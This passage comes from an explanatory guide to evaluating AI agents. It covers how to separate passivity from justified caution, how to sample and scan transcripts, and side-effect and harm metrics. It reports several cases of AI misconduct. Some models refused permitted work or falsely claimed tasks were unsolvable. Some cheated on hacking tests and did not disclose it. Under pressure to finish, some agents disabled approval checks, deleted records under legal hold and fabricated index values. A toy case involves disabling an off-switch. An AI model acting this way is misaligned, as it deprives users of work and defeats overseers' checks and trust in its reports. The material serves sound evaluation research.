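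The careful agent's 13% of null actions could mean that it hesitates a little in every episode. Counting null actions separately by how the episode ended can rule this out. Suppose the agent was idle for 95% of the time in its six timeouts and 2% of the time in the other 94 episodes, which lasted 30 seconds on average. The timeouts would then contain 342 of its 398 idle seconds. Such an agent normally keeps moving but sometimes freezes, so the six timeouts are the runs to read.

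### A busy agent that did nothing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a real agent that resembled the pacing one. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts from nine anonymous models, which each attempted 71 hacking exercises ten times. In each exercise, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text called a flag and enter it with a "submit" tool.

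About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were around 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", and it typically submitted them as if they were flags. B4 called the submit tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. A total count of tool calls would have made it look very active, but separate counts for each tool show that it hardly used the two tools for running commands and code on seven of ten unsolved exercises that AISI examined more closely.

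AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 was able to solve the exercises B4 hadn't attempted. Part of B4's low score came from refusals, which another prompt might have overcome. This matters for safety because people often treat a low score on a hacking test as reassuring.

Transcript length was generally a poor sign of passivity. Transcripts with fewer than 100 messages tended to be successes, because an attempt ended when the agent found the flag. The share of the model's messages that contained a tool call was a more useful measure, since a message without one is closest to a null action. This share was below 75% for three models. Messages without tool calls can contain useful planning, but AISI found that for some models, long ones tended to mark the point where the agent gave up. The agent would declare the task impossible, ask the user for help, or summarise its progress and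 stop.

Variety is harder to count for a language-model agent than for a robot. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* compares two lists of actions by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer list. The paper applies this to repeated runs of the same task, where similar lists mean that the agent is consistent. An evaluator could adapt the method to compare runs of different tasks, where nearly identical lists would be a warning sign, because an agent that responds to its task should usually do different things.

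### Choosing which runs to read

A simple random sample can easily miss the runs that matter. If an evaluator draws ten of the careful agent's 100 episodes, there is a 52% chance that the sample includes none of the six timeouts. It's better to group the episodes by how they ended and sample at random from each group. For this agent, the evaluator could read all four hits, all six timeouts and ten of the 90 goals.

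Such a sample contains too many unusual runs, so the evaluator has to weight the results:

estimated share = sum over endings of (share of all episodes with that ending × share of those read that show the behaviour)

If the agent waited for no visible reason in all six timeouts, none of the four hits and one of the ten goals, it did so in 7 of the 20 runs, or 35%. Weighting each outcome by its share of all 100 episodes gives an estimate of 0.06 × 1 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.15, or 15%.

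The sample must include runs with perfect safety scores, because idle runs are most likely to be found among them. If an evaluator reads 30 of these runs at random and finds no idle agent, up to about 10% of such runs could still be idle, by the same formula that gives the upper bound for zero violations.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends deliberately adding some runs to those being read, such as runs that nearly reached a step limit, had tool errors, succeeded in suspiciously few steps, or failed an easy task when the agent had solved harder ones. It also suggests reading only the beginning and end of some transcripts to cover more of them. That works well for finding agents that gave up, but it will miss a harmful action in the middle.

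The evaluator should write down the categories before reading the runs that count. For the room, they might be:

- making progress towards the goal
- waiting for a visible reason, such as an obstacle in the way
- waiting without a visible reason
- moving without making progress
- unable to act, for instance because the robot is stuck in a wall
- other

Without fixed categories, a reader can easily call a pause "cautious" in one agent and "idle" in another. But good categories are hard to devise before reading any runs, so *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) develops them on some transcripts and checks them on others. Hiding the agent's name and score from the reader also helps.

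### When reading changed the result

Kapoor and colleagues had to discard a whole set of results after reading logs while building the HAL leaderboard. They had tested an airline agent from tau-bench's own code repository. The agent's instructions included worked examples, and the logs showed that some of these were tasks from the test itself. The runs had cost about $1,000, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that anyone would have noticed the leak from the scores alone.

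They also had a language model label 1,634 transcripts from three other benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, they found an obstacle in the test environment, such as software that wouldn't install, in 40% of failed runs and 11% of successful ones. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, the figures were 56% and 2%. The second gap is partly due to the definition, which counted only runs that ended without a final answer. It's also unclear how many of the failed runs would have succeeded without the obstacle, because an agent that gets past one may fail at the next. Still, an evaluator who assumed that every agent that failed was passive or incapable would often be wrong.

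Agents can also fail to answer because they follow an instruction too strictly. AssistantBench's tasks tell agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes gave no answer even though the transcripts show it had found the information it needed. In the results table, these blank answers look like inability.

Kirgis and colleagues used transcripts to check the airline tasks in tau-bench. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those where more capable agents did worse. Language models then judged whether the agent should have passed, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. Excluding these tasks raised the average pass^5 (tasks passed in all of five attempts) from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents.

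The agents didn't pass any more tasks than before. An average of 20.8% of 50 tasks is 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% of 25 is 10.0. The agents had reliably passed almost none of the excluded tasks, so the score nearly doubled because the number of tasks halved. If the excluded tasks were faulty, removing them is the right correction. But excluding tasks partly because agents failed them will raise the average even if the tasks are sound, so the result depends on the manual check. The do-nothing agent also needs another run on the remaining 25 tasks, because its score there depends on how many of the 19 tasks it could pass are still included.

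The transcripts also showed a difference that was not visible in pass^5. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. A do-nothing agent would never give in, so it would also do well on this measure.

### Automated readers and their mistakes

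When evaluators have thousands of transcripts, they usually rely on a scanner, a program or language model that labels them. The simplest scanners search for keywords. After agents scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Dubois and colleagues searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few refusals but missed others because the models refused in many different ways.

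They then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and persistent refusal. On a validation set of 400 samples, this scanner's F1 score for detecting a refusal was 0.998. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged runs that are real refusals) and recall (the share of real refusals that are flagged), so a perfect score is 1. The scanner chose the correct category 99.0% of the time.

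When Dubois and colleagues looked through these results, they noticed that some models had abandoned the task and claimed it was unsolvable. Their definition of an indirect refusal hadn't covered this, so they added it and ran the scanner again. A scanner can therefore match human labels almost perfectly even though the definition used for both leaves out a form of inactivity.

Two automated checks of the same model can also give different impressions. AISI's keyword search found a standard refusal in 10% of the transcripts from another model, B5, and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31%. A language-model scan for refusals and signs of giving up found almost none for B5. Both results can be correct because the keyword search counted transcripts that contained a phrase at least once, whereas the scan measured the share of messages and covered only 20 of the 71 exercises.

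High agreement with humans can be as misleading as a low violation rate. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) tested a language model that grades the answers of web agents, and it agreed with human labels on 48 of 50 answers (96%). But the humans had marked 43 of the 50 answers as wrong, so a judge that marked everything wrong without reading it would have agreed 86% of the time. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

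kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The humans and the judge each marked 14% of the answers as correct, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.14² + 0.86² = 0.76. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or 0.83, compared with 0 for the judge that never reads. But the sample has only seven correct answers. The judge recognised six of them, and the 95% Wilson interval for the share it recognised is 49% to 97%. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports similar kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 for a judge of agent runs, based on a majority vote over several readings.

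Evaluators who use a language model as a judge should report its wrong passes and wrong failures separately. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) had people check 225 answers that the judge had passed and 225 that it had failed. The judge was wrong about 22 of the passes and 9 of the failures, so its passes were less trustworthy than its failures. This check covered final answers, and judging a whole transcript may be harder because the important step can be anywhere in it.

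Whether missed cases or false alarms are worse depends on the purpose. For finding a rare and serious action, Kirgis and colleagues recommend designing the scanner to miss as few cases as possible, because a person can quickly check the flagged runs. For estimating how often agents sit idle, both errors distort the result. Kapoor and colleagues measured only precision. For the three rules they checked, 87% to 100% of flagged runs were real cases, but the number of missed cases is unknown. To estimate that number, someone has to read runs that the scanner did not flag.

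Averaging the results of several scanners can hide a case that only one of them detects. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses three language models to look for cheating in transcripts. Each gives a confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI (2025) reports cases where the average is at least 5. If a model that finds nothing counts as 0, a case that only one model detects, with a confidence of 10, averages 3.3 and is left out of the report. For rare and serious actions, it would be safer for a person to check every case that any model flags.

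Scanners also need to check what the agent did, not just its commentary. An AISI report on cheating in hacking tests, quoted by CyberScoop, found that models "did not reliably report this behavior when asked" and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. An agent's claim that it tried everything is therefore weak evidence unless its tool calls support it.

### Changing the scenario to find the cause

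Reading a run can show that an agent stopped in front of an obstacle, but often not why. To find the cause, the evaluator can change one thing and run the scenario again.

The change has to be one that should alter the agent's behaviour. Robustness tests instead measure whether the agent's success rate holds up after a change. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, for example, rewords the instructions, reorders data fields or makes tools fail. It then divides the success rate after the change by the success rate before it and caps the result at 1. The do-nothing agent passes 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks however they are worded, so it would score 1.

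A better test for passivity adds a second version of the task with a different correct answer. For tau-bench's customer with the non-refundable ticket, the evaluator can keep the conversation the same but make the ticket refundable. An agent that read the ticket should refuse the refund in the first version and issue it in the second. Requiring an agent to pass both versions excludes agents that do nothing, which fail the second, and agents that refund everyone, which fail the first.

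For hazards, these are the most useful changes:

| Change | Result | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | The agent reaches the goal | Paralysis or justified caution |
| Remove the hazard | It still does nothing | Inability, or a fault in the test |
| Widen the gap beside the hazard | It crosses as soon as there is enough room | Justified caution |
| Widen the gap beside the hazard | It stays put, however wide the gap | Paralysis |
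| Start the agent beside the hazard | It hits the hazard | Inability to avoid it, which a lack of encounters had hidden |
| Extend the time limit | It reaches the goal | A slow agent, or a fault in the test if the limit was too short |
| Plant a known violation | The count stays at zero | A fault in the test |

The careful agent's six timeouts look the same in the original results, but using the tests together could reveal three different causes. Suppose the evaluator reruns those episodes without the obstacle and the agent reaches the goal in five. The obstacle was therefore responsible for those five timeouts. The evaluator then puts it back and widens the gap beside it. In three episodes the agent crosses once the gap is a little wider than the robot, which suggests that it had been right to wait. In two it never crosses, which suggests paralysis. In the sixth episode, where removing the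 obstacle made no difference, a replay shows that the simulator had placed the robot partly inside a wall.

Removing a hazard such as an obstacle also changes how the room looks, and a learned agent may react to the unfamiliar view. The evaluator can instead replace the obstacle with something harmless that looks similar, such as a picture of it on the floor, if the agent can tell the two apart. In a test of planted instructions, the evaluator can replace the attacker's text with harmless text of the same length and leave everything else in place. The change also shouldn't affect the random numbers that control other events. Starting the agent beside the hazard can mislead too, since it may do badly there only because it never trained from such a position. The evaluator can start it at several distances instead and look for the point at which its behaviour changes.

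If an agent does nothing even without the hazard, the evaluator still has to find out whether the agent can't do the task or the test is faulty. A short script that sends the right actions through the same controls can help show which. If the script reaches the goal, the controls work and the problem is the agent. If the script also fails, the commands may not be reaching the robot.

### Planting a violation

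Running a reckless agent tests the violation counter only on the violations that agent happens to commit. Every rule therefore needs at least one planted violation, which the evaluator creates deliberately, for example by steering the robot into the obstacle or adding a forbidden tool call to a saved transcript.

The evaluator should plant subtle violations as well as obvious ones, because a detector may catch a head-on crash and miss a light touch. Some faults appear only at high speed. If a simulator checks for contact ten times per second and a robot moves at 5 metres per second, the robot travels half a metre between checks and could pass through an obstacle 30 centimetres thick without the simulator registering a hit. The evaluator should also plant near misses, to check that the detector doesn't count them.

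The same test works for scanners. Dubois and colleagues suggest using synthetic examples when real cases of a category are rare. A scanner that finds all 20 planted cases could still miss up to 14% of similar cases, and it may miss a larger share of real ones, which are often less obvious.

### Rules that nothing triggered

A system can satisfy a rule only because the rule's trigger never occurred, and engineers who verify computer hardware have a test for this. They use model checkers, programs that examine every possible execution of a design. A typical rule is that every request eventually gets a reply. If a design mistake prevents anyone from sending a request, the rule holds only because there is nothing to reply to. In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM called this a vacuous pass and gave an efficient way to detect it, known as vacuity detection. In their experience, about 20% of rules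 typically passed vacuously when they first checked a new hardware design, and these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the rule or the model of the surroundings.

Kupferman and Vardi later defined a vacuous pass more generally, as one where some part of the rule could be replaced with anything else without changing the verdict. For a part that appears only once, it is enough to try the replacement that makes the rule hardest to satisfy.

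An evaluator can apply this to saved trajectories without running the simulator again. Take the rule

always (near the obstacle → slow)

and replace "slow" with "false", which can never be true:

always (near the obstacle → false)

An episode satisfies the new rule only if the agent never comes near the obstacle. The motionless agent satisfies both the original rule and the new one in all 100 episodes, so all its passes are vacuous. The careful agent comes near the obstacle in 94 episodes, so it can satisfy the new rule only in the other six. For this simple rule, the test gives the same answer as counting hazard encounters. It is more useful for rules with several conditions, where it isn't obvious what to count.

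The test's result depends on how the evaluator writes the rule. "Always (no hit)" has no trigger, so replacing "no hit" with "false" makes the rule fail even for the motionless agent, and the test doesn't flag the agent's pass as vacuous. The evaluator has to write "always (near the obstacle → no hit)" to expose the problem. The passive safety rule from robotics already has a trigger, the robot's own movement, so the test would detect a motionless robot's vacuous pass.

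Beer and colleagues' method also produced a witness, an execution in which the trigger occurs and the system obeys the rule. The equivalent in a simulation is an episode in which the agent met the hazard and handled it correctly, and such an episode is a good one to replay. A missing witness means less in a simulation than in hardware. A model checker examines every execution, so a trigger that never occurs is impossible in that hardware design. A trigger that never occurs in a simulation might have occurred in the next episode, because a simulator covers only the episodes that someone ran.

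## When is doing nothing right, and when is it harmful?

Doing nothing is the right choice if a rule forbids the task, if no permitted action can complete it, or if the risk outweighs the benefit. It does harm if someone needs the agent to act, as when a car stops in a lane of fast traffic. If a test rewards every refusal, it favours idle agents, but penalising every refusal favours agents that break rules to finish.

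### Telling a refusal from an empty run

The customer-service test tau2-bench contains many requests that the company's policy requires the agent to refuse. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks and sorted the episodes by two facts:

| | Agent changed the database | Agent changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Task expects a change | Correct action | Missed action |
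| Task expects no change | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

Without added safeguards, the agents made a forbidden change in 58 of 300 airline episodes (19.3%) and 2 of 240 retail episodes (0.8%). The retail tasks contain few requests to refuse, which may explain the gap. The airline rate also understates the problem because it counts tasks where the agent was supposed to make a change. In the original tau-bench, a do-nothing agent passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks. If the same number call for no change here, they would account for 114 of the 300 episodes, and the agents would have made a forbidden change in about half of them. Refusing correctly is therefore a skill that a benchmark should credit.

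The four labels don't measure that skill, however, because an agent that never replies to a forbidden request also gets the label "correct refusal". Im also had two people label 120 episodes. Two of the questions they answered were whether the agent was right to change the database or leave it alone, and whether it handled a legitimate request correctly or properly refused an illegitimate one. An empty run on a forbidden request passes the first question but fails the second.

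A benchmark can include this in its score by combining the fixes for tau-bench. It would count a refusal only if the agent changed nothing, looked up the relevant record and named the rule that applies. A run in which the agent takes no actions would then count as neither a violation nor a refusal.

A program can check the database and the lookup, but someone has to judge the stated reason, and language models did badly at a related task. GPT-4.1 mini, judging from the transcripts, passed all 11 forbidden changes that the annotators confirmed in their sample. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, rejected all 11 when it had the policy document, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered fully correct. It's safer to leave the database decision to the program and check a sample of the judged reasons by hand.

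Safeguards can also cause wrong refusals. One of Im's safeguards used a second model to check each proposed change, and ended the episode after repeated rejections. In one retail episode, the checker blocked a legitimate order change because it couldn't confirm the order's status, which was at character 950 of a tool's output. The checker received only the first 800 characters. The episode ended without a violation, but the customer didn't get the change.

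### When instructions to finish lead to violations

Rewarding completion has a cost too. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave agents three tasks that they could complete only by breaking a documented rule:

- Retention: bring a store of records under its size limit. Deleting everything the instructions allow still leaves it too large, so the agent would have to delete records under a legal hold.
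- Release: put new software into service without the approval that the release manager has yet to give.
- Sharing: send a partner a list that includes customers whose data the privacy policy doesn't allow the company to share.

In each task, the agent could stop, leave the protected items alone and report the problem. Each model had 48 episodes with the standard agent software and 48 with extra pressure to finish. The pressure was an instruction not to leave the task unfinished, plus up to six reminders when the agent tried to stop. No user was present in either condition. Three of the models were open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters.

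| | Violations, standard software | Violations, with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Three open-weight models, all tasks | 38.9% | 68.8% |
| Retention only | 18.8% | 56.2% |
| Release only | 66.7% | 97.9% |
| Sharing only | 31.2% | 52.1% |
| One commercial model, all tasks | 0% | 27.1% |

Programs scored the final state of the files and databases, and the transcripts show clear violations. Some agents switched off the approval check, and others raised the size limit instead of reducing the store. One deleted the protected files and then recreated their index entries with invented values.

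The increase across all three tasks is good evidence that pressure to finish causes violations in the open-weight models. The commercial result is narrower, because 11 of that model's 13 violations came from Retention. The model had none in Release, with or without added pressure, which could reflect either resistance or inability. The standard software also includes instructions to keep working, so the first column doesn't show how agents behave without any pressure. Lee and colleagues applied the pressure through instructions, and persistence learned in training may have different effects.

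A do-nothing agent would have a 0% violation rate here, because the violation count doesn't measure whether the agent reported the problem. Lee and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding 254 invalid episodes, mostly ones where the model returned nothing, instead of counting them as safe. But all the tasks were unsolvable, so the violation rate can't show how often an agent would give up on a task it could have finished properly. They measured the benefit of persistence separately, on ten hard optimisation problems, where the same pressure raised the share of episodes with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9%.

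They also tested whether a user's replies would help. With the pressure still applied, the open-weight models' violation rate fell to 41.7% when a simulated user kept asking the agent to justify its last action, and to 47.2% when the user's turn contained only a note that there was no response. Both conditions added pauses and an approval step, so much of the improvement may have come from those rather than from the questions. A user who told the agent "I trust you" left the rate at 65.3%.

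A score that penalises stopping can create the same pressure. Suppose a benchmark detects half of all violations, and awards 1 point for reaching the goal, 0 for stopping and −v for a detected violation. On an unsolvable task, breaking the rule earns 0.5 − 0.5v on average, so stopping is better only if v is above 1. If the benchmark also deducts 1 point for stopping, stopping is better only if v is above 3. Penalties for inactivity, such as CARLA's for driving too slowly, therefore belong only in scenarios that an agent can complete within the rules.

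### Harm by omission

A violation count usually leaves out harm that the agent allowed to happen. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action in the same circumstances:

harm = average of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

Utility is a number that measures how well off a person is. In one example, half of all patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have recovered on their own.

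The next table gives results per 100 patients. The last column is calculated from the example and is not a published result. The calculation uses treatment 1 as the default and depends on the assumption that treatment 2's fatal reactions are unrelated to how a patient would have responded to treatment 1.

| Doctor's choice | Deaths | Harmed, compared with no treatment | Harmed, compared with treatment 1 |
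|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Treatment 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 20 | 10 | 16 |

A doctor who never treats anyone does no harm by definition if the default is no treatment, even though 30 more patients die than under treatment 1. Those 30 deaths count as harm if the default is treatment 1. Richens and colleagues allow either kind of default, and suggest a placebo for measuring the harm of a medicine and standard clinical practice for measuring the harm of negligent decisions. For an agent responsible for a patient, standard clinical practice is the better default.

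Their method also takes utility into account. It maximises utility − λ × harm, where λ sets how much extra weight harm gets. With survival worth 1 and no treatment as the default, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and no treatment scores 0.5, whatever the value of λ. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so doing nothing beats it only if λ is above 3.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) replaces the default action with a default utility, the level of well-being against which harm is judged. An evaluator could then count an untreated patient's death as harm, if the lack of treatment caused it, without naming a default action.

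### Why side-effect penalties favour inaction

Researchers who study side effects face the same choice of comparison. They want an agent to do its task without breaking other things, and without the designers having to list everything it might break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

total reward = task reward − β × d

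The weight β is set by the designers, and d measures how far the current state is from a baseline state. In relative reachability, d is the average loss of access to other states:

d = average over all states x of max(0, R(baseline, x) − R(current, x))

R(s, x) is close to 1 if the agent can get from s to x quickly, and 0 if it can't get there at all. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so d goes up. Breaking a second vase raises d further.

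Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a set of additional reward functions, which can be random. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how much the agent could earn from each of them:

penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, null)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent can expect to earn from the i-th additional reward function after taking action a in state s. For the null action, the two terms are identical and the penalty is zero. The penalty is never negative, so an agent that minimises the penalty alone has no reason to do anything but the null action.

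Adding a task reward helps only if the penalty's weight, λ, is low enough. In Turner and colleagues' small grid worlds, reaching the goal usually earns 1 point and ends the episode, so the agent can't earn any of the additional rewards afterward. They divide the penalty by the total the agent could have earned after the null action, which makes the penalty for finishing exactly λ. The net reward for finishing is therefore 1 − λ, or 0.33 at their default λ of 0.67. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes, so 1 is the break-even penalty here, like the one for collisions.

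The choice of baseline can also produce strange behaviour:

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it, because eating it would change the world |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back to break |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its last action | The agent escapes a penalty for damage that would also have followed from doing nothing |

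The first two problems appeared in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments. The third baseline, called stepwise inaction, avoided both. It has to account for effects several steps ahead, because otherwise an agent that puts a vase on the belt would receive no penalty when the vase breaks later.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the remaining problem with a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing at any moment, the car crashes, so the baseline includes a crash and the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Letting go of the wheel also carries no penalty, because it is the null action. They suggest following the road as a better baseline, but note that such a policy is hard to define for tasks in general.

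Turner and colleagues tested their method in five grid worlds, and the full version achieved the best outcome in all of them. In one, the agent could reach the goal only by disabling its own off-switch, so the best outcome was to let the episode end without reaching it. An agent that does nothing would pass this test but fail another, in which the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner. Succeeding in both kinds of scenario shows that the method doesn't work simply by making the agent passive.

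### Comparing with a safe default policy

Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, compare a vehicle's behaviour with a default policy of braking as hard as possible. They needed a comparison because a vehicle may start in a state where it can't avoid a collision. Penalising it for every collision would then push the Lagrange multiplier up indefinitely. In simplified form, their measure is

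harm = average of max(0, V(agent) − max(0, V(default)))

V is the worst future violation of a safety limit, and is positive only if the vehicle breaks the limit. If braking would lead to a violation of 5, but the agent swerves and the violation is only 2, the harm is 0. If braking would have avoided any violation, the same swerve has a harm of 2. Braking and swerving are compared under the same random events, such as the grip of the road.

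The tests used a rover in a U-shaped corridor and a truck parking its trailer. The rover's default policy also steered it towards the middle of the corridor. Success means reaching the goal safely from a start where the default would have been safe. Direct Behavior Specification, the earlier method in the table, limits how often violations happen but doesn't compare them with a default.

| Method | Rover: success | Rover: chance of harm | Truck: success | Truck: chance of harm |
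|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 95% | 6% | 90% | 18% |
| Limit on the amount of harm | 96% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Limit on the probability of harm | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |

The higher success rates show that the agents didn't reduce harm by refusing to drive. The harm figures alone wouldn't show this, because a vehicle that always follows the default causes zero harm by definition.

The starting states also show that braking isn't always safe. Braking, the default policy, failed to prevent a violation from 50% of the rover's starting states and 22% of the truck's. These percentages depend on how Vaskov and colleagues chose the states, so they don't indicate how often braking fails on real roads. But some trained agents avoided violations that braking would not have prevented.

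Both simulations had only one vehicle. On a motorway, braking to a stop could cause a rear-end crash, so an evaluator would need a different default, such as moving to the hard shoulder. The default has to be a policy the evaluator would accept from a responsible operator, because the measure doesn't count any harm that the default would also have caused.

### Deciding on the right outcome before the test

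An evaluator can label each scenario before running the tested agent, by answering four questions:

1. Does a rule forbid what the user wants? If so, the agent should refuse and give the reason.
2. Is there a permitted way to reach the goal? If an expert or a search program finds one, there is. If the evaluator can prove that there isn't, the agent should stop and report the problem. If neither is possible, the scenario shouldn't count for or against stopping.
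3. What happens if the agent does nothing? Running a do-nothing agent on the scenario gives the answer. If the situation gets worse, the agent has to act or reach a safe state before it stops.
4. Is acting worth the risk? The evaluator should compare it with the result of stopping safely, and include the harm that a delay would cause.

The fourth answer can change even if the physical scenario doesn't. In the room example, the careful agent scored −0.10 with a collision penalty of 25, so staying put was better. If the robot is carrying urgent medicine and failing to deliver it adds a penalty of 0.5, staying put scores −0.50. The careful agent fails to deliver in 10% of episodes, so it scores −0.15, and setting off is better.

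Whether doing nothing is right also depends on the agent's skill. Labelling each scenario by what a competent reference agent can do keeps the label the same for every agent. An agent that stops because it is less capable than the reference should then fail the task, but it should still rank above one that tries and hurts someone.

The label should state what counts as a pass:

| Scenario | Right outcome | Requirements for a pass |
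|---|---|---|
| A customer wants a refund that the rules forbid | Refuse | No refund, and a reply with the correct reason |
| The records under legal hold don't fit the size limit | Stop and report | Protected records intact, permitted deletions done, conflict reported |
| A car develops a fault on a motorway | Stop safely | The car reaches the hard shoulder without a collision |
| A patient needs a standard treatment | Act | The correct treatment, in time |
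| A power grid is stable without intervention, as in some L2RPN scenarios | Wait | The grid keeps running, with no harmful changes |

A do-nothing agent passes only the last of these. That pass is correct, but the evaluator should pair the scenario with one where the grid needs intervention. Some labels also have to change during an episode. For example, a delivery robot should keep going until a closed door blocks every route, then stop and report it. The label must specify the event that changes the right outcome.

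Two people should independently label whether the agent should act in each scenario before they see any results. Im's annotators disagreed on at least one question in 62 of 120 episodes, and they agreed least about whether the agent had complied with the policy. If the two labelers read the same rules and still can't agree, the evaluator should clarify the scenario or leave it out of the score.
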